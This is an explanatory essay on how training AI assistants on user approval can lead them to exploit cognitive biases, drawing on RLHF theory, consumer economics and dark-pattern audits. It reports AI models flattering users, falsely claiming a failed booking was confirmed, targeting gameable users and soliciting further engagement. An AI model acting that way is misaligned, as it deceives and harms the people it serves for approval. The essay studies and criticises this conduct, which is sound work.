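# When an assistant trained on user approval starts to exploit cognitive biases

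## What does it mean to train an assistant on approval, and to exploit a bias?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The companies that build them shape their behaviour partly with records of what people liked, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, a star rating, or a choice between two answers. Any such record used in training is an approval signal. Approval is usually a decent guide to quality, but people also misjudge answers in ways that a psychologist could predict, and an assistant trained on their approval may have adapted to those errors too.

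Suppose a man tells an assistant that he wants to put most of his savings into a friend's start-up and has a good feeling about it. The assistant could congratulate him on moving early and tell him that good investors trust their gut. Or it could tell him that a good feeling is no evidence about the company, ask how he would pay the rent if he lost the money, and suggest a much smaller stake. It congratulates him. He likes the answer, clicks the thumbs-up, and invests the money. His click is stored in a database with many others.

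### From a click to a habit

Long before any user gives feedback, a developer pretrains the model on a very large body of text until it can continue almost any document, whether a sales pitch or a sober financial column. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the developer rates them with a set of reward signals and updates the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely. The base policy is the mix of answers the assistant would give before any optimization for approval. Suppose that 30 percent of the base policy's answers congratulate the investor and the rest caution him.

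Developers can get approval signals from paid annotators or from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that user feedback is appealing because it is free, satisfying users is good for business, and their ratings could let an assistant adapt to each person. Annotators typically compare two answers to the same prompt, whereas users rate only the answer they saw, so developers don't learn how those users would have rated a different one.

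People cannot rate every trial answer that a model writes during training, so developers usually train a reward model to predict their ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard recipe (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x, and training adjusts the scores until they reproduce the raters' choices through the formula

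P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores predict an even split. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the congratulations, that answer ends up about one point above the caution, since σ(1) is roughly 0.73. The score keeps no record of why they preferred it. Clear prose and flattery arrive as the same kind of number. (Some methods skip the reward model and train on the thumbs directly, as Williams and colleagues did in their experiments.)

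Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards high scores, with a limit on how far it may drift:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π is the new distribution of answers, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far it has moved from the base policy. The number β sets the optimization pressure. The larger it is, the more drift the developer accepts for a higher score. The penalty works well against bizarre text that the reward model overrates but the base policy would almost never produce. It works less well against flattery, because the base policy already congratulates the investor 30 percent of the time and making that answer more common requires little drift.

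Developers can apply the same kind of pressure without retraining the model. In best-of-N selection, the system draws N answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. If the reward model always scores congratulations above caution, the investor receives congratulations with probability 1 − 0.7^N, which is 30 percent for one draw, 76 percent for four and 99.7 percent for sixteen. In practice, the scores for the two kinds of answer overlap. Shapira and colleagues derive the general condition under which a behaviour becomes more frequent.

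### What approval still decides in 2026

Developers no longer rely on human ratings alone for this later training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback alongside verifiable rewards and rubrics. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Rubrics split quality into explicit criteria that another language model scores, so the outcome depends heavily on how well that model judges. Developers also write long documents about how an assistant should behave. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. Developers often use such documents to generate synthetic training data as well, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

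Approval is still part of training. Anthropic reports in the same card that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", and Sharma and colleagues, two of whom listed Anthropic as their affiliation, write that human feedback continues to play a central role. OpenAI's practice is less clear. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning for reasoning, along with guidelines and model policies, but does not mention user ratings. None of these descriptions gives the weight of approval relative to the rest of training, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a current assistant's behaviour comes from it.

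Approval should matter most for replies that no program can check, such as the one to the investor. Someone could write a rubric with the item "mentions that he could lose everything", but they would have to think of it first. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, describes how the company starts from the written principles in its Model Spec and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to teach its models how to apply them. The trouble lies in applying them, since a model instructed to be supportive could either caution the investor or congratulate him.

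That post followed an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User approval also influenced the decision to launch. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. So a developer could remove user ratings from the reward and still select for approval when it decides which model to release.

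### Where the bias comes in

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable error in judgment or choice, such as favouring what confirms one's view or overweighting the present. Predictability matters for training because raters' random mistakes largely cancel over many comparisons, while mistakes that lean the same way add up to a higher score. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with checkable tasks. A unit test that rewards bad code has been specified wrongly, but a reward model that favours agreement may be reproducing the ratings quite faithfully.

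Bias can enter when a person judges an answer. An annotator may share the investor's optimism about start-ups, or enjoy a warm tone, and rate the worse answer higher. Williams and colleagues add that people rate answers before the consequences show, and often cannot see what an assistant has done. In one of their test settings, the assistant tries to book a ticket and fails, out of the user's view. If it then falsely says "your booking is confirmed", even an unbiased user would approve, because they don't know the booking failed. Some users may also rate strategically, to push a model towards harmful behaviour.

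Bias can also affect how a person acts on an answer. The investor moves his savings because the congratulations strengthened a confidence he already had. The annotator misjudges the answer but doesn't act on it. The misjudgment and the bad choice can each occur without the other. An annotator may overrate an answer that praises a poem, though nobody acts on the praise. A reader may see an accurate table of last year's returns, which any rater would rightly approve, and buy the top performer expecting it to repeat. The worrying case is an answer that wins approval and also leads to a bad choice. When users do the rating, both can happen in the same person within a minute. Williams and colleagues call such users "gameable", meaning that an assistant can get positive feedback from them by harmful means.

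What happens to the investor's money afterwards has no effect on training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses causal diagrams to make this kind of point precise. A system has an incentive to influence something when a path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In the investor's case, the path runs from the answer to his confidence, then to his click, then to the reward. The answer also affects his savings, but no path leads from his savings to the reward. Training therefore pushes the assistant to raise his confidence, but not to protect his savings or to take them.

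The length of time over which a system optimizes also matters. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but a capable one that optimizes over many steps could try. By the same reasoning, an assistant has more opportunity to influence a user if its score depends on whether he comes back next month than if it depends on one answer.

### Informing, persuading, manipulating, exploiting

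An assistant can change what people do without doing anything wrong. It informs the investor if it tells him how much the start-up owes, and persuades him if it argues that his rent should come first. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines this kind of persuasion as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate. Coercion narrows someone's options until only one is rational. Both happen in the open. Manipulation, on this account, is intentional and covert influence on a decision that targets weaknesses in how the person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. A manipulator can lie, but can also exploit cognitive biases without saying anything false, for example by slanting how a choice is framed, mentioning a well-placed number, or remarking on what everyone else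 has chosen. An assistant that opens with a true story about somebody who made forty times his money anchors the investor to that return.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still takes this view, defining AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition fits approval training rather badly, because it is unclear who intends the steering, and the flattery may be in plain sight. The investor might notice that the assistant is flattering him and enjoy it anyway. Susser and colleagues hold that an influence we can see becomes one more consideration in our own decision, so open flattery would not, strictly speaking, manipulate him. That may be right, but he can lose his savings whether or not the flattery counts as manipulation.

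Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not settle which of these a definition must include, and they acknowledge that some are hard to measure. For instance, asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. They count a system as having intent if it can be understood as planning how a behaviour serves an objective, whether or not it has an inner life. This is difficult to establish for a language model because there is no simple way to inspect how it represents the world.

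For approval training, it makes sense to keep the incentive and harm axes, drop the others, and specify how the influence works. Exploitation is then influence that works through a person's predictable error, leaves them worse off by their own informed standards, and raises the score or profit that someone is optimizing.

Influence can work through a bias without exploiting it. For example, the opt-in and opt-out defaults for organ donation that Carroll and colleagues discuss work through inertia, but a default can still serve people well by their own standards.

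"Their own informed standards" excludes other people's preferences. A man who knows the odds, can afford the loss and wants to back his friend anyway is no worse off by his own standards, even if a financial adviser would disagree. Sharma and colleagues describe how a conversation can go against someone's standards, using the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't really hold that view, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Change alone does not count as a loss in this sense, as when someone loses the skill of navigating by the stars but gains GPS.

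Choosing a baseline is difficult. Comparing the investor before and after the conversation is inadequate because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people also change for good reasons. Comparing the congratulations with the caution that the same assistant could have given avoids most of the problem, but somebody still has to judge what an informed investor would have wanted.

Influence counts as exploitation only if it raises a score or profit, which excludes accidents. Training tends to remove a clumsy answer that hurts and annoys the user, because it scores badly, and to keep harmful answers that score well.

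Sycophancy overlaps with exploiting a bias but differs from it. It means affirming a user's belief, plan or self-image when doing so isn't accurate or sound. Shapira and colleagues measure something narrower, agreement with a false stance conveyed in the prompt. Praising a bad poem that the user never shows anyone is sycophantic but exploits nobody. Carroll and colleagues describe the reverse case, a recommender that draws people into a long video series and keeps them watching because they have already spent so much time on it. This exploits anyone who would rather have stopped, without affirming anything.

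### Why nobody has to intend it

Annotators choose between responses, the reward model fits their choices, and an update shifts some of the model's output probabilities. None of these steps requires the model to represent the investor as weak, or the company to want him to lose money. A model might also come to plan such influence, and the definition covers that case without requiring it.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers, a harmless habit that nobody had asked for. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the company traced the habit to the training of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal for good answers accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit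 to other modes. This explanation doesn't require assuming that the model planned anything. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality and removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor.

Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do, even if the definition leaves out intention. They cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, for whom a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about the means. A company that optimizes for clicks and never checks why people click comes close to fitting that description. It also can't count on noticing the problem by chance. OpenAI's employees spotted the goblins immediately because they were strange, but when an assistant congratulates a user on a bad investment, it looks like good service and gets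 a thumbs-up.

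## When does exploiting biased consumers pay?

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a firm tries to raise its profit instead of an approval score. Profit is easy to define mathematically, so their models can give exact conditions under which exploiting a customer's mistake earns more than serving the customer well. They usually divide consumers into naive ones, who don't foresee their own error or a hidden cost, and sophisticated ones, who do. Sophisticated consumers may have as little self-control as naive ones, but they know it.

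### Contracts for people who misjudge themselves

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self Control*, asked what contract a profit-maximizing firm would offer to people who overweight the present and only partly realize it. Exercise is an example, because the effort comes now and the benefit later. Suppose a woman joining a gym expects to go ten times a month but will go only four times. If the gym lowers its charge per visit by $1, she expects to save $10 a month and will accept a monthly fee $10 higher. The gym gives up only $4 in visit charges, so it gains $6. In the model, firms keep making this trade until a visit costs the member less than it costs the gym.

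Borrowing works the other way round, because the borrower enjoys the money before repaying it. A cardholder who expects to owe $100 for a year but ends up owing $500 thinks a ten-percentage-point rise in the interest rate will cost him $10, when it will cost $50. The bank can compensate him with $10 in airline miles and keep the other $40. People also underestimate how likely they are to renew a contract, so firms delay their fees and make it costly to leave. DellaVigna and Malmendier find contracts that fit these predictions in several industries, including gambling, life insurance, mobile phones and time-shares.

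A gym member who knows she overweights the present might want the same contract, because free visits make it easier to get herself to go. In the model, this bias lowers consumers' welfare only if they are naive about it. So we can't tell from a contract's form alone whether a firm is exploiting anyone.

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier used attendance records to follow 7,752 members of three US health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per expected visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit, and gave up about $600 in savings over their membership. Some may have paid extra to motivate themselves, but people who wanted to commit to going had no reason to pay more for the right to cancel. Members on monthly contracts did pay more for that right,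 yet they were 17 percent more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed for a year. This pattern fits people who expect to cancel when they stop going, and then put it off.

### Hidden prices

Customers can also overlook part of the price. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), model a firm that sells a basic product, such as a hotel room or a printer, along with an add-on, such as parking or ink. The firm can advertise the add-on's price for free or hide it. If all customers were sophisticated, hiding the price would backfire, because they would assume it was high. But naive customers don't think about the add-on unless someone draws their attention to it.

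Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide and the extras cost the hotel nothing. The hotel can charge at most $30 for the extras before guests refuse to pay. A guest who knows about the charge can avoid it by making other arrangements, at a cost of $10 in money and trouble. If the hotel advertises the extras, it can charge everyone $10, the most an informed guest will pay. If it hides a $30 charge, informed guests expect it and make other arrangements, so only the naive ones pay. With a share α of naive guests, hiding earns 30α per guest and advertising earns 10. Hiding pays when

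α > 10/30, or about 33 percent.

In general, exploitation pays only if the share of naive consumers exceeds the cost of avoiding the add-on divided by the highest price the firm can charge for it. Cheaper ways to avoid the charge lower this threshold because they protect only people who know they need them, and they also limit what the hotel could earn by being open about the charge.

Now let many hotels compete until none of them makes a profit. Hotels that hide the charge use the money from extras to lower the advertised price of the room:

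| Share of naive guests | Average revenue from extras | Room price | Naive guest pays | Informed guest's total cost, including $10 of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6 | $94 | $124 | $104 |
| 50% | $15 | $85 | $115 | $95 |
| 80% | $24 | $76 | $106 | $86 |

An honest rival could charge $100 for the room, include the extras for free and advertise to warn guests about other hotels' hidden charges. Suppose half of all guests are naive and one of them sees the warning. She now knows how to avoid the charge, so she stays at her current hotel, which will cost her $95. The rival has paid for the advertisement without winning a customer. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. If only 20 percent of guests were naive, her current hotel would cost her $104 and she would switch, so hotels could not keep hiding the charge.

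Informed guests benefit from the arrangement. In the middle row, they pay $15 less than their rooms cost the hotel, and naive guests pay $15 more. The hotel would like to turn away informed guests, but it can't tell them apart from naive ones when they book. The arrangement is also wasteful, because half the guests each spend $10 avoiding extras that cost nothing to provide.

Above the threshold, hidden prices are sustainable but not inevitable. If half the guests are naive and a rival's warning would reach half of those, a quarter of all guests would stay naive, and the market could settle into either hidden or open prices. If the warning would reach only a fifth of the naive guests, 40 percent of all guests would stay naive, and hidden prices would be the only stable outcome as long as warnings cost anything.

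Surveys suggest that in some markets the naive share is well above a third. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink could cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. About half the respondents to a UK Treasury survey had no idea what their own bank charged for common services. Gabaix and Laibson acknowledge that people may also not know a price because it is hard to find, and that someone who doesn't know the price of ink may still expect it to be high.

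### When competition protects people

In the table, naive guests pay less as their share grows. If everyone were naive, the room would cost $70 and each guest would pay $100 including the hidden $30, the same as if everyone understood the full price. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, a survey of this literature, call this result "safety in markets". Firms overcharge on the part of the price that people ignore, but competition makes them return the profit by lowering the part that people notice. A monopolist has no such pressure, so it charges as much for the room as guests will knowingly pay and adds the hidden $30 on top.

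The result is fragile even in competitive markets, because once some customers are sophisticated, part of the money goes to them instead. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite free UK bank accounts, which overdraft fees help fund. A judge called this model a "reverse Robin Hood exercise". The customers who pay those fees have significantly lower incomes than the rest.

Firms may also be unable to lower the visible price any further. A bank that paid people to open accounts would attract many who wanted only the payment, and customers may distrust an offer that looks too cheap. When the visible price can't fall, firms keep whatever they earn from hidden charges. This could help explain why, in a 1991 study that the survey discusses, credit-card issuers earned far more than the rest of the banking industry although the market looked competitive. Similarly, the developer of a free chatbot can't easily return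 hidden gains through a lower price, though it could spend them on a better service.

Even when naive customers get all the money back, they may buy something they shouldn't. A traveller who values a room at $90 will book it at $70 and end up paying $100. Firms may also redesign the product around the mistake. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model of credit, lenders offer larger loans than borrowers should take, because more debt brings in more interest that the borrowers don't expect to pay. Even slightly naive borrowers lose a lot, because the lender chooses terms under which misjudging their own patience a little changes their repayment a lot.

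More competitors can make prices clearer or more confusing, depending on whether it is easier to educate customers or to confuse them. Assume that the visible price has reached its floor and that the product is worth its full price. If one firm's warning can educate the whole market, then with enough firms, some firm will have such a small share of the hidden profits that it does better by warning customers. If one firm can instead confuse the whole market, more competition encourages confusion, because firms can no longer earn high margins from customers who compare offers easily. Heidhues and Kőszegi know of no research on which assumption fits which real market. They report one discouraging case, Mexico's privatized pension funds, which were nearly identical and fairly numerous. A typical worker's deposit of 100 pesos, earning 5 percent a year after inflation, would have been worth 95.4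 pesos after five years of fees.

### Sellers who know no psychology

The hotel in these models knows exactly how many of its guests are naive, which few real managers do. *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar, 1999) argues that sellers hardly need such knowledge. They try out different packaging, advertisements and prices. Some of these make a product seem safer or more useful than it is, and firms that use them take sales from firms that don't. Over time, the surviving firms behave "as if they had the requisite knowledge and training" to manipulate people, even if nobody in them has studied psychology.

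Hanson and Kysar argue that sellers can exploit consumers' biases without predicting whether those biases will lead people to overestimate or underestimate a product's risks. They concede that psychologists cannot make that prediction, because different biases have opposing effects. But techniques that lower perceived risk survive in the market and those that raise it disappear, and this can happen even with biases that no researcher has discovered. They also point to a study of child-safety caps on medicines, which did not reduce poisonings as expected, apparently because parents relied on the caps and took less care. They reason that if regulators can create false confidence by accident, firms that profit from it can surely create it too.

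Hanson and Kysar go too far in calling manipulation inevitable. In a hotel market where 20 percent of guests are naive, hiding the extra charge loses money, and the market selection they describe would favour hotels with open prices. Their companion article, from the same year, collects evidence from petrol stations, supermarkets and, above all, the cigarette industry. But cigarette companies spent decades on sophisticated marketing, so their case is better evidence that manipulation pays than that firms arrive at it unintentionally.

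The economic models support the weaker claim that firms don't need to understand consumers' biases to exploit them. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that the outcome is the same if firms have no theory of consumer behaviour and find the most profitable product some other way. Good intentions don't help much. In a competitive market, a firm that wants to help naive customers but has to break even cannot offer them a better deal that they would accept, because it looks worse to them. Training on approval is similar, but it selects for high-scoring answers instead of profitable practices.

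### Finding the naive customers

So far, the hotel has made every guest the same offer, so it needed many naive guests for hiding the charge to be more profitable. Suppose only 20 guests in 1,000 are naive. Hiding the charge from everyone earns $600, while advertising extras at $10 earns $10,000. If the hotel could identify the 20, it could hide a $30 charge from them, advertise to the rest and earn $10,400. With perfect identification, hiding the charge from even one naive guest is worthwhile if finding her costs less than the $20 gained.

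Real predictions are less accurate. Suppose an algorithm flags 18 of the 20 naive guests, along with 20 informed guests by mistake. About 47 percent of the flagged group is naive, which is more than a third, so hiding the charge from that group is profitable. If the algorithm flagged 60 informed guests by mistake, the naive share would fall to 23 percent and hiding the charge would lose money. The threshold now applies to the group the firm can single out rather than the whole market. Williams and colleagues found that language models can also learn to target in this way, even when only 2 percent of users in training were gameable.

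A firm needs outside information to tell naive customers from sophisticated ones, because both may expect to avoid a charge and so choose the same contract. According to Heidhues and Kőszegi, this gives firms a reason to collect data on individuals even in competitive markets, where data on ordinary tastes would be worth little.

They also describe a model by Johannes Johnen in which one firm has better data than its rivals, for instance from watching its existing customers. For simplicity, this example assumes that informed guests can avoid the charge without effort or expense. If 2 percent of guests are naive, a rival that can't tell which ones they are loses money on any room priced below $99.40. The firm with the data can offer naive guests that same price, collect the hidden $30 and keep $29.40 from each. If all the hotels had the same data, they would compete for these guests until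 the room price fell to $70, which would give the $30 back to the guests. A naive customer therefore does worst when only one seller knows they are naive, and a developer whose assistant has talked with someone for months could be that seller.

Heidhues and Kőszegi cite some evidence, which they describe as inconclusive, that lenders already target less sophisticated consumers. In one study, lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at this group. In another, card companies sent less educated borrowers offers with low introductory rates and high late fees.

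### What might stop it

Exploiting biased customers pays less if they learn from experience. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to customers who face the same add-on repeatedly. Suppose every guest faces the $30 charge five times, and naive guests pay it twice before they catch on. Over the five stays, hiding the charge earns $60 from each naive guest, while being open about a $10 charge earns $50 from every guest. Hiding is therefore more profitable only if over 83 percent of guests are naive, compared with 33 percent for a single stay. Bank customers seem to learn, since the fees they pay fall the longer they have held an account. But some customers remain naive because new ones keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges.

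Learning also depends on how soon users can tell that a choice was bad. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, model a platform that repeatedly offers a user one of several products. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are, and the user slowly learns their true quality. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, explains that the platform can learn which products are glossy from the experience of similar users, so it knows about a user's mistake before the user does. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform gains little by exploiting it, and its knowledge helps the user find good products. If the gloss lasts, the user ends up worse off. A larger choice of products increases the harm, because the platform has more low-quality, glossy ones to show. By this reasoning,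 bad restaurant tips should be less of a problem than bad advice about retirement savings, because users may need decades to discover that the savings advice was bad.

Customers could learn from one another through reviews and a firm's reputation. Gabaix and Laibson mention the view that firms with high add-on prices are short-sighted and would earn more in the long run from a good reputation. In their model, though, a hotel guest who discovers an add-on charge has no reason to leave, so when the charge is exposed, the hotel loses some revenue from extras but does not lose guests to an honest rival. Independent reviewers such as *Consumer Reports* help, but they are often short of money, and some advisers profit from consumers' confusion. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend active investing, which gives readers a reason to keep buying the magazines.

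Customers also have to notice when a review is missing. Heidhues and Kőszegi discuss a study of films that studios had not let critics see in advance. Audiences could have guessed that the studios expected bad reviews, yet these films earned more in US cinemas than reviewed films of similar quality, and left viewers disappointed.

A different reply is that personalization does a great deal of good, which would be lost if firms couldn't tailor their offers. Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen accept much of this in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (2023). In their example, an algorithm could tell someone with diabetes about a product that suits their condition. Varying prices by income or taste can also let more people afford a product. They worry about customers who lack information or have biases. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill says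 the harm is significantly larger when people pay more because of a stronger bias than because they are richer or like the product more. Sunstein and Bar-Gill also discuss the costs of forbidding personalization in *Algorithmic Harm* (2026), a response to critics of their book on the subject.

In an example from Heidhues and Kőszegi, a monopoly bank learns which of its customers often overdraw their accounts. If those customers overdraw knowingly, because they value the credit, the bank gains by lowering their overdraft fee and charging more for the account, since they will pay more for an account with cheaper credit. If they overdraw by mistake, they won't pay more for an account with a low overdraft fee, because they don't expect to overdraw. The bank then makes more money by raising the fee.

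## What have audits of dark patterns found on websites and in chatbots?

A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them. One example is a hotel hiding its charge for extras. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for tricks he saw on shopping and travel websites. Researchers have since counted dark patterns on thousands of websites and, more recently, in conversations with chatbots.

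### How an audit works

An auditor starts with a taxonomy that defines each pattern to look for. She then samples websites or conversations and sets a coding rule for deciding when a pattern is present. For example, she could count every countdown timer, or only those that restart after reaching zero. The second rule would give a lower rate on the same websites.

These judgments are partly subjective, so two people usually code some of the same items separately. The share of items on which they agree can be misleading when a pattern is rare. Suppose two coders each flag 10 of 100 pages, and 5 of those pages are the same. They agree on 90 pages: the 5 that both flagged and the 85 that neither did. But if each had picked 10 pages at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

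κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Shopping websites

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known web audit. The researchers wrote a program that visited about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites, put products in the cart and headed for the checkout, saving about 13 million pieces of text along the way. They removed duplicates, grouped similar pieces into 10,277 clusters, and picked out 1,768 that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers separately coded 200 of these clusters, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.74, and one coded the rest.

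"Dark Patterns at Scale", a study of shopping websites, found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11 percent of the sample. The most common were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393) and messages about what other shoppers were doing (313). More popular sites were more likely to have dark patterns. Every four hours for five days, a program revisited sites whose messages changed, to check for false claims. The researchers identified 234 patterns as deceptive. The rest pressured or steered shoppers but were not shown to make false claims. The study also found 22 companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns, so a shop could install one without knowing any psychology.

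The 11 percent is a lower bound. The program read only text, so it missed tricks that rely on colour or layout, and it looked only at product, cart and checkout pages. It found just five cases of hidden costs, the pattern closest to the hotel's charge. Sites often reveal such costs at the end of a purchase, and in a test the program reached the checkout for only 66 of 100 products. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found at least one dark pattern in 95 percent of popular mobile apps. The two audits used different samples and coding methods, so their figures don't show how much more common dark patterns are in apps than on websites.

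An audit of this kind counts patterns without testing whether they work. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested this in an experiment that measured sign-ups for a suspicious service. According to a summary by Shi and colleagues, people shown subtle dark patterns were more than twice as likely to sign up as people shown a control design. Aggressive patterns provoked backlash and distrust, while subtle ones often went unnoticed. Less educated people were more susceptible to the subtle designs, but every group was highly vulnerable.

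### Can an AI agent do the auditing?

Mathur and colleagues automated the browsing but still needed people to judge the results. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tested whether an AI agent could do both. They chose data brokers, which trade in personal information, because California law gives people a right to see the data these companies hold on them. A researcher first worked through the request process on 100 brokers' websites, stopping just before submitting anything. Even trained coders found the results hard to judge. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52 on the first 20 websites and 0.74 on the next 20, after they had discussed their disagreements.

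An agent built on GPT-5 then repeated the task, looking for eight patterns. Given only their definitions, it was right 71 percent of the time. An agent that always answered "absent" would have been right about 63 percent of the time, since the reported error rates imply that the patterns were present in about 37 percent of cases. Telling the agent to act as an auditor made it flag more patterns, many of them wrongly. Worked examples helped a lot. With examples and step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose to 87 percent. It found 74 percent of the patterns the human coders had found, and 88 percent of those it reported were correct.

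The agent was best at detecting patterns visible on a single screen, such as unnecessary extra steps. It found only 40 percent of the cases of hidden information, which an auditor can often recognize only by comparing several pages. As a result, it reported hidden information on 21 percent of the sites it completed, whereas the human coders' rate works out to about 45 percent. Sun and colleagues then ran it on 356 more brokers and again got 21 percent, which is probably also far too low.

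The agent also failed to finish the process on 13 percent of the first group of sites and 21 percent of the second, often because of crashes or security checks such as CAPTCHAs. The software's success flag showed failure rates of 5 and 11 percent. An agent like this can extend a human audit to many more sites, but somebody has to check a sample of its work, including sites where it reports nothing.

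### Dark patterns in conversation

Auditing a chatbot requires a different kind of sample, because its replies depend on what the user writes. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of dark pattern and gave them to 14 models from five companies. Three of those models also judged the replies. On average, 48 percent of replies contained the pattern being tested, with rates ranging from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

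The most common pattern, at 79 percent, was "sneaking", which here means changing what a text means when the user only asked for a rewording or summary. User retention, or fostering a sense of friendship, came next at 77 percent, followed by producing harmful content at 55 percent, posing as a person at 35 percent, favouring the developer's own products at 29 percent and sycophancy at 13 percent.

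Some of these categories fit the idea of a dark pattern better than others. The user-retention prompts came from imaginary users who asked for friendship, including one who'd had a rough day and had nobody to talk to. A warm reply might be what that person would want on reflection. Writing a harmful essay on request is wrong, but it doesn't steer the user.

The low rate for sycophancy isn't very reassuring either. Those prompts promoted conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as a flat Earth, which are easier for a chatbot to resist than a man's good feeling about his friend's start-up. The judges were also less reliable on sycophancy. Each judge's kappa with human coders was between 0.70 and 0.75 across all categories, but between 0.27 and 0.73 for sycophancy. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the lowest kappa for sycophancy, still agreed with the humans on 89 percent of replies, mostly because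 sycophancy was rare.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and two versions of GPT-5.6, in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, with instructions to coax the model into a failure, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the result. The benchmark covers 809 good and bad behaviours, many of them unrelated to dark patterns. Models avoided the bad behaviours in 53 percent of conversations. The rate ranged from 30 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, and was 65 percent in career and financial matters.

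They did much worse at avoiding flattery and efforts to keep the user talking. Across 60 conversations for each behaviour, they avoided excessive praise in 37 percent and avoided soliciting further engagement in only one conversation (1.7 percent).

In one case, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help him weigh a stable job against an offer in another city. The model suggested a way to compare them and asked sensible questions. When he grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it told him to turn the offer down. He challenged this, and it admitted it had been too certain. A real user who wanted certainty might well have given the blunt answer a thumbs-up and never challenged it.

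We can't tell whether models have become better or worse, because the two benchmarks used different prompts, conversation lengths and judges. Comparisons between companies may also be biased, because GPT-5.6 Luna judged itself and its sibling, and those two models took the top two places. Kran and colleagues had noticed that their Gemini judge was lenient towards Gemini models on brand bias. But outside experts agreed with the newer benchmark's judge in 83 percent of the cases they reviewed, so large differences in score between models are probably real.

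### When the user says goodbye

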